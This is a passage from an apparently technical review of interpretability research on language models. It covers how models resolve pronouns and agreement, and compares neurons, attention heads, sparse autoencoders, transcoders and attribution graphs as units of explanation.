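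Only "sister" refers to a person, while "bike" does not, so a head that simply marks people would respond to the patch just like a head that marks members of a group. The sentences containing "with" help distinguish these two accounts because they keep the same two people. In those sentences, L17H9 attended to "Mary" and "with" but hardly at all to "sister", which fits the grouping account better. However, this evidence again comes from attention at the last word.

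Patching L13H6 accounted for around 25% of the probability difference, but the evidence that it links pronouns to their antecedents is its attention pattern. When the researchers added "them" to the sentence, the head attended from it to the whole phrase, most strongly to "and" and "sister". They suggest that the head tracks who is who without directly choosing the pronoun. Kadem and Zheng note that models can lose most of their heads without catastrophic damage, so even a head with a clear attention pattern may be dispensable.

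Dang and colleagues hardly studied feed-forward layers. Patching a late one strongly affected the plural pronoun, but they don't know what that layer does. They were more interested in what each head does than in a complete circuit. They are also unsure whether these heads handle only coreference, the use of several expressions for the same person or thing.

The same attention patterns appeared with a second sentence template, and in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2 Medium. But all the sentences had two things side by side in one phrase. "They" can also refer to people mentioned separately, as in "John came to the store with Mary. They bought some milk", and other heads might handle such cases.

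### Which earlier nouns a model considers

Gender rules out John as the antecedent of "her" in "When John saw Mary and her sister", but it doesn't help with "him" in "Mike thought Kevin hated him", where both names are male. Grammar allows "him" to mean Mike but not Kevin, a restriction linguists call Principle B. Most reading-time studies suggest that people apply it immediately, since the gender of the excluded noun does not affect how long they spend on the pronoun.

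Davis (2022), in *Incremental Processing of Principle B*, tested GPT-2 XL, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-3. The measure was surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, so an unexpected word has a high value. To measure the effect of the noun just before the verb, Davis subtracted the surprisal of "him" when that noun was male from its surprisal when the noun was female:

effect = surprisal("him" after "Fred thought Kathy hated") − surprisal("him" after "Mike thought Kevin hated")

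The effect would be zero if excluded nouns had no influence on a model's pronoun predictions. It was negative in all four models, meaning that "him" was more likely after "Kathy" than after "Kevin". The effect was positive for nouns that can be the antecedent.

In "The book about Fred worried him", Fred is the nearest noun and a possible antecedent, and the models predicted a pronoun that matched Fred's gender. So they had learned something about sentence structure and were not simply avoiding the nearest noun. The gender of an excluded noun still affected their predictions, though, and this effect may even help them predict text. A writer who has just mentioned two men may avoid "him" because it is unclear, which would make the word more common after "Kathy hated".

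These tests measured only the models' output, so they do not identify the components involved. Davis points out that they also can't establish whom a model takes "him" to refer to.

### Keeping the technician's pronoun

The third task is surprisingly hard for language models. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) gave models short stories with a gap to fill. In one, a technician thinks "he" is having a bad day, while a customer is full of energy because "she" has slept well. The last sentence returns to the technician, who reports finishing a repair, and leaves a blank for the technician's pronoun.

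The stories come from a dataset that Gautam and colleagues published in 2024. They found that one sentence about another person reduced accuracy by 34%, although people make virtually no errors. Trinley and colleagues tested ten models trained to follow instructions. The table shows six of them, with the last three columns giving accuracy for each pronoun when the customer is mentioned:

| Model | Without customer | With customer | "he" | "she" | "they" |
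|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.2% | 51.2% | 33.3% | 24.4% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90.4% | 48.8% | 51.2% | 33.3% | 62.2% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 55.4% | 42.8% | 62.5% | 61.9% | 3.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 69.6% | 46.0% | 98.8% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.6% | 80.4% | 88.7% | 71.4% | 81.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.4% | 43.2% | 90.5% | 34.5% | 3.7% |

Guessing among three pronouns would give 33% accuracy. A high score for one pronoun can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B was right about "they" 97% of the time but did poorly on the other two, so it seems to have answered "they" in most cases. Qwen2.5-7B appears to have favoured "he" in the same way.

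### How models connect people with their attributes

To do the task properly, a model must record that "he" belongs to the technician and "she" to the customer. Researchers call this binding. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposes that models attach an abstract label, or binding ID, to each entity and its attributes. Suppose a text says that Ann lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome:

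1. The vectors for "Ann" and "Paris" both include label 0, and those for "Bob" and "Rome" include label 1.
2. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the attribute with Bob's label.
3. It finds "Rome" and answers with it.

The evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers swapped the vectors of the two attributes. The model still connected Ann with Paris, because the label had moved with the vector. If the model looked up attributes by their place in the text, it should have connected her with Rome.

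Other studies, including one by Prakash and colleagues in 2024, found that models retrieve an attribute through the position of its group, such as "the second person mentioned". This is compatible with the swap experiment if the label records the group's order, because moving a vector would then move the label "second" with it.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes this positional mechanism as the prevailing view and proposes two more:

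- **Lexical:** the model looks for the group that contains "Bob" and returns the other member, "Rome".
- **Reflexive:** the model uses a direct pointer to "Rome" that comes from "Rome" itself. If researchers patch this pointer into a text that doesn't contain "Rome", retrieval fails.

The lexical mechanism requires the queried word to come before its partner. The vector at "he" can include information about the technician in "The technician thought that he", but not in "Because he was tired, the technician went home", where "technician" comes later. According to Trinley and colleagues, *Mixing Mechanisms* found that a purely positional account works poorly as the number of bound entities grows. This led them to test a combination of mechanisms for pronouns.

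### Binding, recency and stereotype

Trinley and colleagues considered three ways in which a model might choose the technician's pronoun. If the story calls the technician "they" and the customer "she", each predicts a different answer:

| Mechanism | What the model uses | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | the pronoun given to the technician | they |
| Recency | the latest pronoun in the story | she |
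| Stereotype | the pronoun it associates with technicians | he |

In six of the models, the researchers used a version of DAS to look for directions that carry each mechanism's choice from one story to another. At the best layer for each mechanism, the swaps produced the predicted pronoun in 60 to 100% of cases. All three mechanisms therefore seemed to be present, and none was the strongest in every model.

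It is less clear that the three mechanisms (recency, binding and stereotype) are distinct. The researchers built one set of stories to isolate each mechanism and tested every direction on all three sets. The recency directions did best on the recency stories in all six models. But the binding directions never did best on the binding stories, and they often scored about the same as the stereotype directions. These results are better evidence that recency is separate from the other two than that all three are separate.

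The measure of stereotypes is also questionable. The researchers asked each model for a pronoun without the rest of the story. OLMo-2-1B chose "he" for every occupation, including nurse, so its measured stereotype is just a preference for "he". OLMo-2-7B chose "she" for most occupations, even engineer and surgeon, yet in the full task it was right far more often when the answer was "he". Its preference without the story is therefore a poor guide to its errors in the full task.

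### What "91–99.5%" measures

Trinley and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a simple formula that gives each pronoun *a* a score:

score(*a*) = *w*_B · [*a* = *b*] + *w*_R(*r*) · [*a* = *r*] + *w*_S(*s*) · [*a* = *s*]

Here *b*, *r* and *s* are the pronouns predicted by binding, recency and stereotype. Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities for "he", "she" and "they". The researchers chose the weights *w* to make these probabilities match those the model gave after they patched in vectors from another story.

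They report that this combination accounts for 91 to 99.5% of the models' behaviour. The figure does not mean that it predicts 91 to 99.5% of answers correctly. It is the Jensen-Shannon similarity between two sets of probabilities, which is 1 when they are identical. With *P* for the model's probabilities, *Q* for the formula's and *M* for their average, it is

similarity = 1 − ½ [KL(*P*, *M*) + KL(*Q*, *M*)]

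where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

Two sets of probabilities can be very similar even if they rank different pronouns first. If the model gives "he" 45%, "she" 40% and "they" 15%, and the formula gives them 40%, 45% and 15%, the similarity is about 0.998 (using base-2 logarithms), although the most likely pronoun is "he" for the model and "she" for the formula. Even a formula that always gave each pronoun a third would score about 0.92 against a model with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

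The scores are more useful for comparing formulas. Formulas with only one mechanism scored between 0.70 and 0.99. For OLMo-2-32B, each mechanism alone scored at least 0.98, and all three together scored 0.991. Combining them helped more for Qwen2.5-7B, raising the score from 0.870 for the best single mechanism to 0.915.

Removing binding often made little difference, and in OLMo-2-13B it raised the score from 0.953 to 0.975. Trinley and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on recency and stereotype. This may be true, but the comparison favours those two. Each has a separate weight for every pronoun, so it can represent a general preference for "he", whereas binding has just one weight.

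### Two copying routes

The researchers then looked for the attention heads involved. They expected recency to use heads that copy single tokens, and binding and stereotype to use heads that copy a whole concept, here an occupation and its pronoun. Feucht and colleagues had found both kinds of induction head in other tasks.

Trinley and colleagues selected heads by patching and then set their outputs to zero at the last position, one after another. The table shows accuracy on 50 new examples for each route:

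| Model | Concept-copying heads removed | Accuracy | Token-copying heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 21 | 0.48 → 0.76 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 → 0.16 | 72 | 0.80 → 0.44 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 → 0.16 | 41 | 0.34 → 0.08 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 → 0.70 | 61 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 49 | 0.80 → 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 → 0.30 | 1 | 0.46 → 0.90 |

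The paper reports a change of +0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B's token-copying heads, but the accuracies it reports differ by only 0.28. For OLMo-2-7B, it reports a change of −0.36, but the difference is −0.26.

The concept-copying results are more convincing. Removing 11 heads from OLMo-2-1B reduced its accuracy from 0.94 to 0.16, while removing 11 random heads reduced it by only 0.07. An accuracy of 0.16 is below chance, so the model tended to choose a wrong pronoun rather than guess. Another route may have taken over, though setting outputs to zero can also disturb a model in unrelated ways. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy barely changed, and removing random heads had the same effect.

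In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a single token-copying head raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90. Trinley and colleagues take this as evidence that the two routes compete, and that removing the head stopped the model from copying the latest pronoun. However, in their example for this test, the technician's sentence comes after the customer's, so the latest pronoun is the technician's own and copying it would have given the right answer. The head clearly affects accuracy, but their explanation does not fit the example.

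The two routes are harder to interpret because the researchers selected heads by patching between stories with the same sentences in a different order. A head that always passes on the technician's pronoun would produce nearly the same output for both orders, so the test could miss it.

The prompts also listed "he", "she" and "they" as multiple-choice options after the story, so the last pronoun before the answer was one of the options, not the customer's. A head that copies the latest pronoun in ordinary text might behave differently on these prompts.

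### Number for verbs and for pronouns

Verb agreement and pronouns both depend on number. "The consultants" requires "are" rather than "is", and "themselves" rather than "herself". *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) tests whether GPT-2 uses the same parts for both tasks. For pronouns, it uses sentences such as "The consultants that the parents loved doubted themselves", where grammar determines the antecedent.

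Circuit probing searches within one attention or feed-forward layer. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns which columns of the weight matrices to keep so that their outputs are similar for two singular nouns and different for a singular and a plural noun. A penalty for each column kept limits the size of the selection. Researchers then remove the selected columns from the full model to test whether it still chooses the right word.

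In the smallest GPT-2, both searches led to the attention heads of layer 6. Removing the selected columns made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", and between "himself/herself" and "themselves". The same happened with sentences containing an additional noun, a type the researchers had not used in the search. Removing the same number of random columns did not make the model worse.

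The two selections overlapped very little, which surprised Lepori and colleagues, but heads 0, 3 and 7 seemed most important for both tasks. A researcher comparing whole heads might conclude that verbs and pronouns share a mechanism, while one comparing columns would conclude that they don't.

Little overlap between the selected columns doesn't prove that the mechanisms are separate. If several sets of columns carry the same information, two searches could select different sets even for the same task. Running the verb search twice would show how much overlap to expect when the task is the same. A more direct test would be to remove the columns selected for verbs and see whether the model can still choose "themselves".

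Verb agreement and pronouns probably share an earlier step. Lepori and colleagues searched for the parts of the model that work out the number of the second noun in phrases such as "the farmer near the parents", and found them in the first feed-forward layer. Removing these parts reduced subject-verb agreement almost to chance, although the search had used only the number of the second noun, not that of the subject. The parts therefore seem to register number for nouns in general, and the model could use the same information for pronouns.

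In GPT-2 Medium, the method found a circuit for pronouns in the attention heads of layer 7 but none for verb agreement. The researchers suggest that several layers may each handle verb agreement, so removing parts of one layer would not be enough to disrupt it.

### Meaning or cue

In the experiment with Mary's sister and her bike, a model could interpret the pronoun by checking whether the second noun is a person, without using the meaning of the sentence. Replacing "waved at" with "photographed" would help test this, because John could photograph both Mary and the bike. The change should make "them" more probable if the model uses the meaning of the verb, but should have little effect if it only checks whether the second noun is a person.

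"It" makes the problem harder because the word is the same for every thing it can refer to. Predicting "it" correctly therefore reveals nothing about the antecedent. Researchers need a follow-up question, and sentences where simple cues fail:

- Ann poured water from the jug into the glass until it was full.
- Ann poured water from the jug into the glass until it was empty.

"It" means the glass in the first sentence and the jug in the second. A model might still get both right because "full" often occurs near "glass" in its training text. To rule this out, researchers could swap the two nouns, so that Ann pours from the glass into the jug. The words are the same, but "it" in the first sentence now means the jug. A model that relies only on which words occur together would not change its answer.

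A head like L13H6, which attends from a pronoun back to its antecedent, could not resolve the pronoun here by itself. The model processes "it" before reaching "full" or "empty", so it can only settle the antecedent at a later position. An experiment that examined only the attention pattern of "it" would miss that later step.

Patching could then test how the model reaches its answer. Suppose researchers find a direction, at the token "full" or later, that represents the antecedent. Changing it to represent the jug instead of the glass should change the answer to "What was full?" and related predictions, such as which container might overflow. Changing the model's information about where the water was going, but not the nouns, should have the same effect. If the answer depended only on the pairing of "full" with "glass", this second patch would have no effect.

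A model could pass all these tests with a narrow rule about pouring. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the same components also work in unrelated situations, such as "The ladder didn't reach the window because it was too short", where neither noun is a container and nothing moves from one to the other.

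## Neurons, heads or learned features: choosing the unit of explanation

Researchers have explained agreement in Pythia-1b mostly with neurons. They have explained GPT-2's choice between two names with whole attention heads, and grammatical number in Gemma 2B with a single direction. All of these units have drawbacks. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron fires at plural subjects but also at dates and French text, the label "plural neuron" is accurate only for agreement sentences. A head can also do several unrelated jobs, and a direction is hard to find unless the researcher already knows which property to look for.

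Researchers can also train a second network to find better units, called learned features, inside the model. Whether these features are worth the effort depends partly on why neurons are polysemantic.

### Superposition

The usual explanation is that a model can make use of more features than it has neurons or dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in very small networks trained on artificial data. Each network had to compress a list of feature values *x* into a shorter vector *h* and then recover the list:

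*h* = *W* *x*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ *h* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature. Suppose there are three features, "plural subject", "inside a quotation" and "French text", but *h* has only two entries. The network can arrange the directions as an equilateral triangle, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, it takes the dot product of *h* with that feature's direction. If *b* is 0 and every feature that is present has a value of 1, the results are:

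| Features present | Stored vector *h* | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Plural, quotation | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the overlap does no harm because ReLU removes the negative numbers. When two are present, each weakens the other by half, and when all three are present, they cancel out. Elhage and colleagues call this interference.

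Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning each is absent most of the time. If each of the three is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together and cause errors in only 0.7% of inputs. Giving two features a dimension each and dropping the third would cause errors in 5%. If each feature is present half the time, overlapping has no advantage, because both methods cause errors in half of all inputs.

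With five features and two dimensions, the trained networks kept only the two most important features when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Real models have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

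The toy networks in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) tended to represent frequent features better. The length of a feature's vector was usually close to either 1 or 0, meaning that the network either stored the feature or left it out.

Elhage and colleagues also found that features which never occur together tend to be represented in opposite directions. Number in Gemma 2B looks like this, with plural at one end of a direction and singular at the other, although the model may represent number as one feature with two values. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of their results carries over to real networks. But if a model has more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron, and some neurons have to be polysemantic.

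### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It takes a vector *x* from the model, such as the residual stream at "keys", and rebuilds it from a small selection of a very large set of directions:

*f* = ReLU(*W*_enc (*x* − *b*) + *b*_enc)

*x* ≈ *b* + sum of *f*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ over all features *i*

The direction *v*ᵢ is a feature, and *f*ᵢ is its activation. During training, the autoencoder minimises

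‖reconstruction − *x*‖ + *λ* × (sum of all activations *f*ᵢ)

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes every activation, so most features stay at zero on any given token. A larger *λ* gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The training objective does not specify features such as plurals, but researchers hope that a sparse, accurate description of the vectors will use the same features as the model.

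A transcoder has almost the same form, but it learns to predict the output of a feed-forward layer from the layer's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, minimise

‖FeedForward(*x*) − Transcoder(*x*)‖² + *λ* × (sum of all activations)

An autoencoder describes what a vector contains, while a transcoder describes how a layer turns one vector into another. This makes it easier to connect features in different layers. For two transcoder features at the same token, the direct contribution of the earlier one to the later one's input is

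activation of the earlier feature × (its output vector · the later feature's input vector)

The dot product depends only on weights, so it is the same for every text. With autoencoders, researchers can measure a connection through a feed-forward layer only for particular inputs. They might find that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature in one sentence, without learning whether English surnames would also activate it.

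Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with autoencoders on a layer of Pythia-410m by examining 50 features from each without knowing which method had produced them. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's. The researchers made these judgments themselves, from the texts that activated each feature most, so the result is better evidence that transcoders are at least as good as autoencoders than that either fully explains the layer.

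### Faults in learned features

The most obvious fault is reconstruction error. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained autoencoders with 64 times as many features as the vectors had entries. The autoencoders still failed to capture 1 to 15% of the variance in the vectors, and 17% for one attention layer listed in the appendix. Even a small error can contain something important. When they removed the errors from the residual stream and kept only the features, the model became much worse at agreement.

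Another problem is feature splitting, in which a small autoencoder may find one feature for plural nouns while a larger one may find separate features for plural people, plural tools and plurals at the start of a sentence. Each description can be reasonable, but then the number of features depends on the size of the autoencoder, and the model has no single list of features to discover.

In feature absorption, a general feature stops firing in cases that a more specific one covers. Training can cause this when it penalizes the sum of feature activations. Suppose the vector for "keys" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, "plural" and "key". Two separate features would each have an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2. One feature pointing halfway between them needs an activation of only √2 ≈ 1.41. The autoencoder lowers the penalty by learning a feature for "keys", and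 its "plural" feature then fires on "doors" and "guards" but not on "keys". A researcher who ablated the "plural" feature would find that the model still predicts "are" after "The keys", and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use number there.

Some learned features are polysemantic too. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how a model recalls Michael Jordan's sport using a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

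### Agreement circuits made of features

Marks and colleagues built circuits for verb agreement from autoencoder features in Pythia-70m, a very small model. They used four kinds of sentence, including "The secretaries near the cars" and "The athlete that the managers like". Each node in a circuit is either one feature at one token position or the autoencoder's leftover error at that position. They used integrated gradients to estimate each node's effect on the choice of verb, and kept the nodes whose effect was above a threshold.

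Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's behaviour. When the researchers repeated the search with what they call neurons, they needed about 1,500 to account for half of it. Features also did better on completeness, since removing a few of them destroyed the model's preference for the right verb, while doing the same with neurons meant removing hundreds. The researchers measured faithfulness only from layer 2 upwards, because earlier components often respond to particular words, and the test sentences contained different ones.

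The circuit for relative clauses has 86 nodes. Some features detect the subject's number and promote matching verbs in general. Others detect the start of a phrase or clause after the subject, and attention then moves information about the subject's number to the end of that phrase or clause. More than 85% of the features also appeared in the circuit for prepositional phrases, so the model seems to treat the two structures similarly.

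However, this circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21. The better result, with fewer than 100 nodes, is an average over the four kinds of sentence, and relative clauses may need more nodes. The circuit that people can read is therefore not the one that explains most of the behaviour.

### The case for neurons

Marks and colleagues use "neurons" to mean entries of the residual stream and of the vectors that attention and feed-forward layers output. Arora and colleagues argue that this makes for an unfair comparison. A gated feed-forward layer multiplies its neurons' activations by *W*_down (the down-projection) to produce its output. A single neuron that favours "are" can contribute to nearly every entry of that output, so a search that ranks output entries may need hundreds of them to recover one neuron's effect.

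They tested this on the same four kinds of sentence in Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits made of activations before the down-projection were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries. Autoencoder features still had a slight advantage when the researchers ranked components with integrated gradients, but not with RelP. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on sentences the researchers had not used in the search.

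| Experiment | Model | Unit | Circuit size | Behaviour explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70m | autoencoder features and errors | under 100 | most |
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70m | entries of layer outputs and residual stream | about 1,500 | half |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | neurons before the down-projection | about 200 | nearly all |

Neuron circuits also stayed small when the search used only ordinary sentences instead of minimal pairs, which is useful because real text doesn't come in pairs. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1b is small too, with 18 neurons and one head.

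The test ablates only neurons and leaves the attention heads running, so the 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism. The connections between neurons are also far less sparse than the neurons. When Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 most important neurons and removed connections, they still needed about 100,000 connections to keep faithfulness above 80%.

To show that neurons can also be meaningful, the researchers asked a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search found 257 important neurons, and they picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially relevant. These formed six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", similar to the groups that earlier work had found with transcoders in a different model. Changing the activations of each group except "state" altered the model's top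 answer. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. This is good evidence that some neurons have clear roles, but weaker evidence about the 234 neurons they did not pick.

### What defenders of learned features can answer

A small circuit can still be hard to understand. Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety to rate how interpretable each unit was from 0 to 100. The 30 features with the largest effects on agreement averaged 62.3, compared with 30.2 for neurons. The neurons were again not neurons in the strict sense. The raters tended to look for topics and overlook grammar, labelling a feature as "text about politics", for instance, when "plural nouns" would have been better. This may have lowered the scores of units that handle agreement.

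Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoder features more directly with neurons, setting neuron activations below a threshold to zero because strongly active neurons are easier to interpret. The features did better on every measure, including automatic scores for interpretability. Arora and colleagues object that nobody had run the simplest comparison, in which the same tracing method uses neurons instead of features and ranks them by their effects. A neuron with a low activation can still matter, so a threshold may discard neurons that the circuit needs.

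Agreement may also be unusually easy to explain in terms of neurons. In the toy networks, superposition affected the least important features first, and frequent features tended to be better represented. Grammatical number matters in almost every English sentence, so a model could give it a few dedicated neurons while thousands of rarer properties share others. The Dallas example weakens this argument somewhat, because neurons also worked well as units of explanation there.

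Learned features are probably most useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then read the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those that concerned gender. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy for professions rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its output predicted gender only slightly better than chance. Removing neurons instead of features gave an accuracy of 75.5%. This kind of edit requires units that separate gender from everything else, although a circuit can be faithful without such units.

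Neurons now seem a better starting point than learned features for studying agreement, where researchers know which property they are looking for and can write minimal pairs. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* reached a similar conclusion about feed-forward layers using a different method. The case for learned features is stronger when researchers don't know in advance which property matters.

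### Attribution graphs

The most ambitious use of learned features is the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from one particular prompt to one particular output. Ameisen and colleagues base theirs on a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. The reconstruction of layer *ℓ* is

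*ŷ*^*ℓ* = sum of *W*_dec^(*k*→*ℓ*) *a*^*k* over all layers *k* ≤ *ℓ*

where *a*^*k* contains the activations of the features that read at layer *k*. The researchers trained such transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for an 18-layer model of their own.

In one example, they gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". They built the graph as follows:

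1. They ran the model and saved its attention patterns and the size of the rescaling in each layer normalisation.
2. They replaced the feed-forward layers with the transcoder's features and added each layer's reconstruction error as a separate node, so that the outputs matched the original exactly.
3. They calculated how much each feature contributed to the input of each later one, through the residual stream and the saved attention patterns. A feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.3 contributes 0.6.
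4. They removed the nodes and connections with little influence on "DAG". This step typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and the behaviour explained by 20%.
5. They read the texts that activated each remaining feature, gave it a label and grouped similar ones. Three features for "digital" in different contexts became one group, because all that mattered here was the letter D.
6. They reversed the activations of each group in the original model and checked whether later groups changed as the graph predicted.

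The finished graph has three main paths. The features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these combine in features that promote "DAG". In the last step, reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" reduced the activity of the "say DA_" features, as expected.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software that draws such graphs for open models, and describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the model's steps. According to Neuronpedia, a site that hosts the graphs, researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the work.

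### When the graph differs from the model

The error nodes make the graph's output match the model's on the original prompt, but this does not guarantee that the two work in the same way. Without error correction, the best transcoder for the 18-layer model led to the same most likely token as the original model on only 50% of the test prompts. The test used prompts that the model completed correctly but without great confidence.

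A stricter test is to disturb the features and see whether the effects in the graph's version of the model match those in the original. One layer later, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, and the effects diverged more in size than in direction. Larger transcoders did worse on this test, although they had smaller reconstruction errors.

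Cross-layer features can also hide steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer show a path through seven successive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merges them into features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. But it also omits an interaction that appears in the per-layer graph, where the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature and the two then reinforce each other over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful to its mechanism.

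The choice of unit therefore affects what researchers can learn from an explanation. An agreement circuit that used the same plural signal in ten layers, as Pythia-1b does with its ten neurons at the subject, could appear as a single early feature in a cross-layer graph. A researcher would learn that the plural matters but not how the model strengthens the signal across layers.

### Why a head looked where it did

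Like RelP, the graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that token. In the "DAG" graph, "National" has very little influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects attention patterns, which the graph cannot show. Their tests also held the patterns fixed and so had the same limitation.

A graph could show that a head copied "plural" from "keys" without showing why it didn't copy "singular" from "cabinet", and an explanation of agreement needs both.

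Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this with query-key attributions. If an autoencoder writes the vectors at two positions as sums of features, a head's score for those positions splits into one term for every pair of features:

score = sum of *f*ᵢ(query) × *f*ⱼ(key) × (*v*ᵢᵀ *W*_Qᵀ *W*_K *v*ⱼ) over all pairs *i*, *j*, plus terms for biases and errors

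The largest terms show which feature at the current position matched which feature at the earlier one. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph, so they know which heads to examine.

They tried this on the sentence "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The original graph had a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the answer, so it showed only that the model had copied the name. The attributions revealed two steps:

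1. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to "Aunt" because features for first names match features for titles that precede names. These heads add the information that the name belongs to an aunt.
2. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally". They look for names in general, and more specifically for the names of aunts and uncles.

To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in their contribution to the attention scores of the relevant heads. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted typical aunt names instead. To get this effect, the researchers had to change about 3 to 10% of the model's heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when they held the attention of all other heads fixed, which suggests that other heads normally compensate. The mechanism resembles an induction head, but it matches a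 name's role as well as the repeated word.

Which token a head attends to can determine the model's answer. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. The graphs for both questions contained strong connections from "banana" and didn't make clear why the answers differed. The attributions showed that different heads were responsible for these connections. Some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and others attend to it when the colour doesn't fit. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in these heads' queries was enough to change the answer from yes to no.

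The method still explains scores rather than attention weights, which depend on every token's score. To explain why a head attends more to "keys" than to "cabinet", a researcher has to compare the terms for both nouns. Kamath and colleagues do this by hand and have no automatic way to find the terms that stopped a head from attending to other tokens. Reconstruction errors also sometimes prevent them from tracing a feature to its source, as when they studied how the model identifies the right answer to a multiple-choice question.

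### Features spread over several heads

The head may be the wrong unit of explanation, even when researchers can explain individual heads well. One attention job could be spread over several heads, just as a feature can be spread over many neurons. Researchers call this attention superposition.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, looked for features spread across several attention heads. They used a modified transcoder whose features can move between tokens. In the first version, each feature moved according to its own fixed mixture of the attention patterns of all heads in a layer. In the second, each feature could use only one head. The second version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and more of them linked apparently unrelated tokens.

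A function may also span several layers. The researchers trained one autoencoder on the value vectors of two layers together and a separate one on each layer. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined.

They present these as early, informal results, and the evidence is indirect. A feature that combines several heads will also give a shorter description if the heads simply do the same job, as GPT-2's three name movers largely do. In true superposition, no single head would do the job cleanly, and Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed case. Agreement in Pythia-1b is not a good candidate because one head accounts for most of the circuit's effect.

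### Working with the weights

To learn features, researchers leave the model unchanged and train a second network to describe it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead train the model with most of its weights at zero, so that its circuits are small from the start. In the smallest GPT-2, every neuron has 768 input weights, one for each entry of the residual stream. If 99% of them were zero, the neuron would read from about eight entries, and a researcher could check each one.

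Zero weights also make individual entries of the residual stream more meaningful. An ordinary model's residual stream has no preferred axes, but rotating a sparse model's residual stream would fill its matrices with nonzero weights, so training favours some sets of axes over others.

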